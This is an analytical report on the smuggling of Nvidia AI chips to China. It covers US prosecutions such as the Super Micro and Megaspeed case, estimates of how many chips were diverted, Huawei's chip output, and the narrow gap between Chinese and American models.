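Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in Texas on 10 October 2025, but the public did not learn of it until 8 December. Between those dates, agents arrested Benlin Yuan in Virginia and Fanyue Gong in New York. A sealed plea lets investigators pursue other suspects without alerting them that someone has confessed. The local outlet Covering Katy News described the convictions of Hsu and Hao Global as the first under a new federal initiative against illegal technology exports.

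Hsu admitted the largest number of chips that prosecutors specified in any of these five cases. According to court documents cited by CyberScoop, he and others used Hao Global to export or try to export more than 7,000 H100s and H200s. The chips were worth at least $160 million, or about $23,000 each, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. That total includes attempted exports, so it overstates the value of the chips that arrived. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million that originated in China. Agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash across the operation.

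According to the charges against Gong, accomplices bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for somebody else, and told sellers that the customers were in the United States or in countries where exports did not need a licence. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The export papers called the chips generic computer parts, so the labels and paperwork would have hidden from customs officers that these were Nvidia chips.

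Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. When federal agents detained some of the equipment, he allegedly directed discussions about a story to get it released. The seizure gave investigators evidence as well as chips, because the owners had to explain themselves or abandon the goods.

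Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026. Yuan faced up to 20 years and Gong up to 10.

The Justice Department announced the operation on the day that Trump said China could buy H200s. Nicholas Ganjei, the US Attorney in Houston, said that "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology". At a news conference he compared the smuggled chips to shooting a bullet and the weaker chips approved for export to throwing one, but the smuggled chips included H200s. He also said that the smuggled chips were "not AI like ChatGPT", though his department noted in its announcement that they are used in generative AI and large language models.

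The prosecution is legally consistent with the new policy, because Hsu's crime was exporting without permission and a later decision to license some sales does not excuse it. Licensed buyers must also accept conditions on who uses the chips, which smuggling evades. But Trump's decision makes it harder to argue that an H200 in China is dangerous whoever owns it, and a defence lawyer could raise that point when asking for a shorter sentence.

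Nvidia responded that sales of older products on the secondary market faced strict scrutiny and that it would work with the government to prevent second-hand smuggling, Axios reported. This response does not quite fit the alleged scheme, in which the buyers gave sellers false information about who the customers were.

#### Thailand, and the Chinese government as a customer

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to send millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China through Thailand. According to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026), they allegedly disguised the shipments as sales to legitimate businesses in other countries and arranged some transactions to avoid raising suppliers' suspicions.

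The case against Greg Lui, announced on 1 October 2026, involves far more money, an alleged $300 million. Lui owned EarthMade Computer, a reseller in City of Industry, California. According to the indictment, as reported by Kovar (2026) in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, Lui ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million in one transaction and shipped them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An accomplice allegedly later told a Malaysian official that they had gone to a buyer in China. At that price, about $281,000 each, $300 million would pay for more than a thousand servers.

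EarthMade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024, although shipping companies normally charge for moving goods and do not pay for them. ALX's consignees in Southeast Asia, by contrast, paid nothing, and the money came from China. In both cases, someone comparing the invoices with the bank records could have seen that the declared recipient was probably not the real customer.

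The FBI made the most serious claim about Lui. Roman Rozhavsky, who leads its Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, said Lui had allegedly sold "the Chinese government" hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of American technology, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). If that is right, it is much better evidence for the controls than a sale to a Chinese internet company. But Rozhavsky named no ministry or military unit in that statement, so the buyer could have been a military laboratory or a civilian office. A trial may not establish who bought the servers, because prosecutors can convict Lui by proving that he knowingly sent them to China without a licence.

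### What the schemes had in common

In most of these cases, prosecutors describe a buyer in the United States that looked like an ordinary customer. Janford claimed to be an estate agency, and EarthMade was a real reseller that listed many servers on its website. Buying within the United States meant the smugglers did not have to apply for an export licence at the first step, and it gave the supplier fewer reasons to ask questions.

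The next step was to name a false user in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, to which exporters could generally send AI chips without a licence until November 2026. All three have busy ports and a growing number of real data centres, so another shipment of servers attracted little attention. In Gatekeeper, by contrast, the shipments allegedly went from American warehouses to China, Hong Kong and other destinations under false descriptions.

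This pattern may reflect the limits of American investigators' access as much as the way smugglers work. Investigators can subpoena an American company's bank records, search its office and arrest its owner. They have much less access to a Malaysian company that buys servers from a distributor in Taiwan and sells them to a Chinese customer, even though American law covers the chips. Smuggling that takes place entirely outside the United States is therefore probably underrepresented among the prosecutions.

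### Suspects and evidence abroad

American prosecutors mostly cannot reach the people who ordered the chips. Gong and Yuan allegedly conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, but none of those employees were among the four defendants announced in December 2025. The United States has no extradition treaty with China and suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. Because American courts cannot start a criminal trial without the defendant, prosecutors who indict someone in Shenzhen have to wait until that person travels to a country willing to hand them over.

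Evidence is hard to get for similar reasons. The best proof of diversion would be a server in a Chinese data centre whose serial number matches one on an American invoice. But a 2018 Chinese law bars people and organisations in China from helping foreign criminal proceedings without their government's approval. Prosecutors therefore concentrate on what happened before the chips reached China. Messages, payments and false declarations can be enough to prove a conspiracy, but they may not show who is using the chips.

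In Southeast Asia, investigators depend on local governments. The accomplice who spoke to the Malaysian official in the Lui case gave prosecutors valuable evidence, but the rules on hearsay and a defendant's right to confront witnesses could keep the statement from a jury unless the accomplice testifies in court. Local police also enforce their own laws, not American export rules. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over suspicious server sales, alleging that they had misled the suppliers about who would use the machines.

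Delay also limits the results. Lui's alleged exports ended in 2024, but he was not arrested until October 2026. By then the servers could have been running for two years or more. Investigators recovered hardware in the Tampa and Gatekeeper cases because they intervened while goods were still in transit, but the 400 A100s from the first two shipments in the Tampa case had already left.

### Seventeen defendants

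The two departments did not list the seventeen defendants in their November total. The five cases in the table involve thirteen people and one company, and the Super Micro case adds three people. That makes seventeen defendants in six investigations, so these are very likely the ones the government meant.

The departments said that the allegations concerned "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". The total reaches billions only because of the Super Micro case, which Kovar puts at $2.5 billion of servers. Gatekeeper and Lui together total roughly $460 million, and the remaining three cases add perhaps tens of millions. The Super Micro case therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the alleged value, and its outcome will largely determine how significant the whole campaign looks.

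At least four of the seventeen had pleaded guilty by 8 December 2026: Hsu, Hao Global, the Tampa man and Ting-Wei Sun, a Super Micro contractor. Sun's plea appeared in a court filing on 9 October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). On 8 December prosecutors unsealed an indictment against an additional defendant, a Chinese electronics executive who allegedly worked on Megaspeed's behalf, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

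The same November statement credited the Commerce Department with an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties compared with the Biden administration. It gave no sums or dates, and the claim is hard to reconcile with known cases. BIS fined the hard-drive maker Seagate $300 million in April 2023. Eighteen times that fine alone is $5.4 billion, more than twenty times what Applied Materials agreed to pay in 2026. The departments may have been comparing something other than total fines.

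### Military and economic reasons

Officials justify the prosecutions on economic and national-security grounds, often together. John Eisenberg, head of the National Security Division, said after Lui's arrest that the division would protect America's advantage in chips from "illegal diversion by our economic and military adversaries". Bill Essayli, the senior federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, spoke of keeping the technology from strengthening adversaries' "military capabilities". Rozhavsky had said in March that enforcing export controls was critical to "safeguarding America's economic and national security".

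The prosecutors' language is closer to China's description of the controls than to BIS's October 2022 justification, which did not cite commercial rivalry. But the economic argument has some basis in law. In ECRA, Congress wrote that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. By that reasoning, losing an industrial lead is a security problem even if no army uses the chips.

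Prosecutors put the military argument into the Tampa indictment too, along with an allegation that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. That argument is the reason for the licence requirement, but the jury does not have to decide whether it is right. The offence is exporting without a licence, so a defendant whose chips went to a hospital can be as guilty as one whose chips went to a missile designer, though a judge may consider the difference at sentencing. Convictions can therefore show that people broke the controls, but they are little evidence of whether the controls keep computing power from the Chinese military.

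### The Super Intelligence Task Force

In early November 2026 the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is the government's term for AI). *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that it coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Its job includes ensuring that AI is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (quoted in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, Bonk, 2026). Stephen Weiss, one of its co-chairs, is an associate deputy attorney general, so he works in the office that helps run the whole department rather than in the National Security Division.

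That remit covers much more than smuggled chips. It could include a fraudster who clones voices with AI or a company whose AI agent breaks the law. Prosecutors were already pursuing chip cases without the Task Force. The National Security Division's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section had worked with local US Attorneys on ALX, Tampa and Gatekeeper, and Lui was arrested a month before the Task Force existed. The Task Force could still help by settling which office leads when a case involves both smuggled hardware and the misuse of a model, or by telling the White House how a planned change in export policy might affect a trial.

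The department's first guidance issued with the Task Force, on 3 December, explained how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026). Weiss urged companies to limit what their AI agents may do, monitor the effects as they happen and welcome independent testing. This advice is of little use to a distributor trying to judge whether a buyer, such as an estate agency in Tampa ordering fifty H200s, really needs the chips.

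## How many chips were diverted, and what difference they made

The indictments cover only the smuggling that American investigators traced. Researchers outside government have tried to estimate the rest, and their figures range from about ten thousand chips in one year to the equivalent of more than a million H100s over two years. The strategic case for the controls depends partly on how many chips reached China, since the controls can preserve a lead only if they keep the chips out, and partly on what Chinese developers can do without those chips.

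### Counting the sellers

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 restricted chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, the same two researchers had seen a 50% chance that the number would exceed 12,500, but newspapers had since described single orders of more than 2,000 chips. The researchers also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips and servers.

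Their main method was to multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising online. Grunewald and Fist assumed there were between 38 and 150, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The lowest figures give 38 × 17 × 12, or about 7,800 chips a year, and the highest give 1.8 million. The geometric means of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month, which give 75 × 130 × 12, or 117,000 chips a year.

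The researchers' computer model repeated this kind of calculation many times with random values from each range. It also included a 20 per cent chance that a second route operated alongside the first. On that route, up to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia served as fronts, bought chips in bulk and sent 40 to 99 per cent of them to China. This helps explain why the published median is higher than 117,000.

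The weakest input to the estimate is the number of chips per seller. News reports suggested an average of about 200 a year, and 75 sellers at that rate would move only 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist assumed more because a few deals were enormous, though they acknowledged that journalists are more likely to hear about big orders. Reporters had confirmed only 25 of the 70 sellers, some of the listings were probably fake, and some chips may have been counted twice because they passed through two sellers. The estimate could also miss companies that smuggle chips for their own use, since they have no reason to advertise.

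### Counting the cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on the AI industry. An H100-equivalent is the amount of 8-bit arithmetic that one H100 can do, so a single B200 counts as more than two.

The researchers first added up the public allegations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases accounted for 252,000 of the H100-equivalents. For Megaspeed, they took the 136,000 chips it had reportedly imported, subtracted the 86,000 that Nvidia had located, and treated the remaining 50,000 as possibly diverted. They were stricter about Hao Global. Hsu's plea covered more than 7,000 chips, but they counted only the 1,776 that they believed had reached China.

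They then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had detected. A simplified version of the sum shows how this works:

- Count three-quarters of the alleged Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed ones and all the others, which gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents.
- Take off a fifth for inaccurate reporting, which leaves 153,000.
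- Assume that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, and multiply by four to get 612,000.

Epoch AI's full model gave a median estimate of 530,000 by this method. The group also made an estimate by counting sellers in China, much as Grunewald and Fist had done, and got 700,000. Its combined estimate was 660,000.

The detection rate affects the total far more than any other input. If investigators and journalists catch 80 per cent of smuggling, the simplified total falls to 191,000, and if they catch 10 per cent, it rises to 1.5 million. Nobody has measured the rate for AI chips. Epoch AI chose about 25 per cent partly because researchers have found similar rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

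News reports have turned one of these figures into a stronger claim. In *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), NBC News reported that smuggled chips equalled at least 25 per cent of those that Chinese AI companies had obtained legally. Epoch AI instead compared the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations with everything China had imported legally or made itself. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts legal imports alone at about 460,000, and the alleged chips would equal about 61 per cent of that. Neither percentage is a firm minimum, because some of the alleged chips may never have reached China.

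ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that China had smuggled in 452,000 H100-equivalents over the same two years. The three estimates support one another less than they appear to, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI borrowed part of their method. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after its author accounted for a single case, the Super Micro charges.

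Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so an importer there has less reason to disguise them than an exporter in Malaysia. At $281,000 per server, the price in the Lui indictment, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 11,400 servers, or 91,000 chips at eight per server. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap is only suggestive evidence of smuggling. Smuggling probably reached hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but any more exact figure depends on guesses about unobserved shipments.

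### Where China's computing power comes from

Smuggling was only one source. ChinaTalk estimated the others too, again in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
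| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these figures, stopping all smuggling would have cut China's supply by about a sixth, and stopping all foreign rental would have cut it by more than a third. But the rental figure is the least certain. It is based on known projects in Southeast Asia, including a cluster Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. The four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their computing power served customers headquartered in China.

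Slow connections between China and foreign data centres seem unlikely to be a serious obstacle to training large models on rented chips, because during training the chips constantly exchange data with one another but need little contact with the customer. ChinaTalk was more doubtful, because data takes too long to travel between China and the data centre. Carrying the data by hand is inconvenient, but it gets around both slow connections and the chip controls. Fortune (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. According to Tom's Hardware, the engineers' company had earlier rented the servers through a subsidiary in Singapore, until the Malaysian data centre asked it to register locally to avoid scrutiny.

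Nearly half of the legally purchased total consists of H20s. ChinaTalk counted about 1.5 million of them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That understates their value for running models, because the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100. The rest are mostly A100s, A800s and H800s from before October 2023. High-Flyer, the Chinese investment fund that created the AI developer DeepSeek, already had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

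Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese companies, and many of its processors contain dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Part of this supply, like the smuggled servers, therefore came through gaps in the export controls.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary with what researchers count. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Its later study of customs records found that about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, would be about 14 per cent. By all three estimates, American companies have several times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors.

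### Huawei's output and its memory shortage

Huawei is the Chinese company best placed to replace Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much wider because Huawei's chips are weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an Nvidia H100. Huawei's output for 2026 comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

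Memory explains most of what Huawei can and can't make this year.

| Chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker ChangXin |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and high-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

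China's own factories supply high-bandwidth memory for only 16 per cent of these chips. Half of the chips are 950PRs, which don't use it. They read their memory at 1.6 trillion bytes a second, less than half the speed of an H100, and Huawei intends them for the first stage of answering a request. At that stage the chip processes the whole prompt at once and uses each weight many times, so slow memory matters less. The 910Cs mostly use stockpiled foreign memory. Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of it before BIS restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

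The shortage of memory has replaced an earlier shortage of dies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, forecast in 2025 that Huawei would soon use up its dies from TSMC, but that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could by then make enough. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 fit that forecast. SMIC's best process still fits only about half as many transistors per unit of area as TSMC's, because China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei compensates by linking hundreds of chips, which works for some models but uses more electricity and needs more complicated software.

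Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Even under an optimistic assumption about new Chinese factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. These forecasts depend on how many usable chips factories will get from each wafer, which outsiders can only guess. But the gap is so wide that even large errors would leave Huawei well behind in 2028. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, who worked on chip policy in the Biden administration, used the size of the gap to argue for keeping the controls.

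These figures also help settle a 2022 argument about whether a ban would do Chinese chipmakers more good than harm. The ban clearly brought them customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. But Huawei still lacks the lithography machines and memory it needs, and for now these shortages limit it more than the new customers help. The assumption that China could not soon replace American chips has held up well so far, partly because BIS also restricted tools and memory, which Huawei would otherwise have bought with the extra revenue.

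### What the shortage did

Chinese developers have complained about the controls. When asked about raising money in 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, according to Grunewald and Fist. H200 server prices had tripled by October 2026, which shows that buyers still wanted many more chips than they could get.

The effects are easiest to see in how much computing Chinese companies can offer. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7 per cent of what the largest American site has. Outlook Business reports that DeepSeek is building another data centre in the same region and plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, mainly to run models rather than train them. That would be half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects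 Huawei to make in 2026.

It is harder to show that the shortage changed the models themselves. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) noted in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that from late July to October 2026 Chinese developers released only "Flash" models, which are designed for speed and low cost, while American companies released one flagship after another. A chip shortage would explain that, but so would an ordinary gap between product releases. In late October the Chinese developer Moonshot released a flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

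Developers also lost time moving to Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out in April 2026, and Reuters reported that it was partly trained on Ascend chips. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that this could mean the first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of words and word fragments, or the much smaller adjustments afterwards. Only the first would show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for the most demanding work.

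### DeepSeek in early 2025

DeepSeek's earlier models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, set off the best-known dispute about whether the controls were working. Both performed close to the leading American models of the time. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months, far fewer chips than American companies were thought to need.

Many commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed. A Chinese company had produced an excellent model with chips that BIS had meant to be inferior, and its engineers seemed to have learned to use computing power more efficiently because chips were scarce.

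Grunewald and Fist rejected this reading. They argued that DeepSeek's models came too early to test a real ban, because the company could legally buy H800s until October 2023, and these were only 10 to 30 per cent less capable than the chips available elsewhere. They also argued that DeepSeek would have built better models with better chips.

The first reason is strong. The H800 existed because of the loophole in the 2022 rule, so success with H800s is stronger evidence against that rule's thresholds than against denying chips altogether. The second reason is probably true, but it would be true of any developer, and it doesn't show how much better the models would have been. Neither reason refutes the critics' point about efficiency. DeepSeek showed that a company could come close to the leaders with a few thousand slightly restricted chips. It also published its methods for others to copy,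 but American companies could apply them to far more chips.

### The three-month gap

December 2026 is a better test, because Chinese companies had by then gone three years without legal access to the H800. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the first publicly available closed models to match their scores on a combined index of tests. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led the index with 368.

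This gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

Other measurements give different gaps. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 on another index, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1, which ranks equal to Kimi on Raschka's index. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison made some time after R1, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the secret ones are probably the better guide. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A gap of three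 months is therefore likely an underestimate.

Even so, the gap is small for a country with perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing power. China's best models are not years behind, as some people expected them to be by now under the controls. But the small gap does not show that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows whether Chinese developers would be level with the Americans, or ahead, if they had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips.

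Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi, although no export control limits Amazon's access to chips. Computing power alone therefore does not decide a model's position. Skill, research priorities and the date of the last release also matter, and any of them can move a model by several months.

A national shortage may also do little to prevent one company from training one strong model. By ChinaTalk's figures, the chips inside China would fill more than seventy clusters of 25,000 H100s, each able to do 10^26 operations in about four months. Leading models now need more computation than that, and the chips are spread among many companies, which use them to serve customers. But a determined developer can still gather enough for one large run. The shortage should do more to limit how many experiments a company can try, how many people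 it can serve and how many AI agents it can run at once. An index of test scores doesn't measure these capacities, which may matter more to an economy or an army.

Another explanation for the small gap is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers who do this avoid some of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger model's answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale. If they are right and distillation accounts for much of China's progress, the chip controls could be working as intended while the US loses its advantage through its chatbots' outputs.

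佘 disputes that explanation. Moonshot attributed the improvement in its previous model, K3, to its own design changes, and it then released K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. 佘 considers this a clear counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on copying. It is evidence against that extreme claim, but Moonshot has an obvious interest in crediting its own work, and it could have collected outputs before the defences improved. A model can also benefit from both distillation and original research, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

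Smuggled and rented chips may also help explain the three-month gap, which would mean that the controls were badly enforced rather than badly conceived. Chinese companies were also still using H800s they had bought legally, H20s from 2024 and stockpiled memory. If computing power is as important as supporters of denial believe, the gap should widen once those stocks run down and American companies install the tens of millions of H100-equivalents that Nvidia now makes each year. If the gap stayed at three months through 2027 or 2028, that would be much stronger evidence against their view, unless China had by then obtained many more chips by other routes.

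### Chips and the Chinese military

The official reason for the controls was to keep the chips from the People's Liberation Army, but there is little direct evidence about whether it uses them. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, reported on Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. The records showed that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, inside larger contracts and through companies without proper credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

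Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, far too few to train a leading model but enough for useful research on tasks such as recognising objects in satellite images. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, so the real number is almost certainly higher. Its findings show that institutions with defence ties could still get restricted chips three years after the ban, but not what the chips were for. A Chinese university that works on missiles also teaches medicine and studies the weather, and contracts for servers rarely specify which department will use them.

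There is older, more direct evidence of military buyers. A 2022 CSET study, cited by Grunewald and Fist, found that military units and state-owned defence companies were acquiring American-designed chips despite rules against it. The study, published before the October 2022 ban, supports BIS's argument that sellers could not keep chips from the army by screening individual customers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that tenders, patents and research papers from the military and affiliated institutions mentioned restricted Nvidia chips, including the A100, but it could not establish whether the owners had bought them before the ban. Researchers who mention an A100 in a paper may also have used one at another institution.

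Papers and tenders are also a poor guide to the most sensitive work, which armies keep secret. BIS cannot gather the missing evidence itself, because Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit its investigations inside China. Researchers learned a great deal about American chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers recovered the wreckage, but Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody in China can do the same. The lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that the Chinese military has few such chips, and it leaves officials unable to say how much military computing the controls have prevented.

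## March to December 2026: the Super Micro and Megaspeed case

On 19 March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer Super Micro, and two other men. It is the largest chip-smuggling case, and the accused include a founder of the manufacturer, whereas most cases involve buyers or resellers who allegedly hid the real destination from the manufacturer. On 8 December the department unsealed a replacement indictment that links the case to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that federal agents had been investigating since 2024.

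Liaw sat on Super Micro's board and was its senior vice president for business development, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor and broker described in the indictment as a "fixer", The Washington Times (2026) reported. Officers arrested Liaw and Sun in California, but Chang was still a fugitive in December. Super Micro is not a defendant, which it emphasised in a response quoted in eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

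### The orders from Company-1

The March indictment calls the buyer "Company-1", a company in Southeast Asia. According to Hoodline (2026), prosecutors allege that the three men told Company-1's executives to place large orders for servers. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, and they went through Taiwan. A logistics company then allegedly helped move them to China in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang had worked closely with brokers linked to the Chinese customers, so they would have known who the real buyers were.

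Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China, NBC News reported in *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*. The larger figure covers everything Company-1 ordered, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The rest of the servers may also have gone to China, or Company-1 may have used or resold some of them lawfully. If only the $510 million is counted, the six investigations announced by November 2026 involve about $1 billion of diverted or intercepted goods, roughly half of it in the Super Micro case.

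Export controls rely heavily on sellers to question odd orders. If the allegations are true, that safeguard failed here because a senior sales executive was helping to arrange the orders. Jay Clayton, then the US Attorney in Manhattan, said the defendants had lied "to drive sales and generate revenues", according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

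### Dummy servers

Super Micro audited its customer. Prosecutors say the group prepared for the audits by setting out thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of machines that had already gone to China. The indictment cites video of two people making a warehouse in Southeast Asia look fully stocked. Hoodline describes the dummies as meant to fool the manufacturer's compliance staff, while *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times, says they were used to pass American inspections. On the prosecutors' account, one of Super Micro's own directors helped deceive its compliance staff.

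The trick works because inspectors often do little more than count servers. Nearly all the value of an eight-chip server is in parts hidden inside a labeled metal case. Someone who only checks the serial numbers on the labels against an invoice can't tell whether those parts are there.

Switching the machines on is a much better test. Nvidia's data-centre chips report their serial numbers to software, and the H100 and later models can also sign a message with a secret key built into the chip, which a dummy cannot do. The inspector does not need to test many machines. If a fifth of the 1,000 servers in a warehouse were dummies, the chance that ten picked at random would all be genuine is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Testing ten would therefore give the inspector about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy, and testing twenty would raise it to about 99 per cent. If most of the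 servers were dummies, testing one or two would probably be enough.

A buyer may object that the servers are still in storage and the warehouse lacks the power to run them. That may be true, since a large server needs about 10 kilowatts, but the inspector can take a few to a place with enough power and test them there. A buyer who has left hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of fast-ageing chips in boxes for months should also have to explain why. Even a proper test only shows where the chips are that day, not where they will be the following week or who is using them remotely.

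Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in April 2026. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Sun signed a plea agreement in September. Such agreements often require a defendant to testify against co-defendants. If Sun's does, prosecutors will have a witness who allegedly acted as an intermediary between the manufacturer's staff and the buyers, and who could explain messages that might otherwise look like ordinary sales talk.

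### The investigation of Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on 11 November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons wrote that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024. The company has reportedly imported 136,000 chips, which works out to roughly $35,000 each. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split from a Chinese games business, 7Road, in 2023. The split mattered because the headquarters test of October 2023 covered any company with a Chinese parent.

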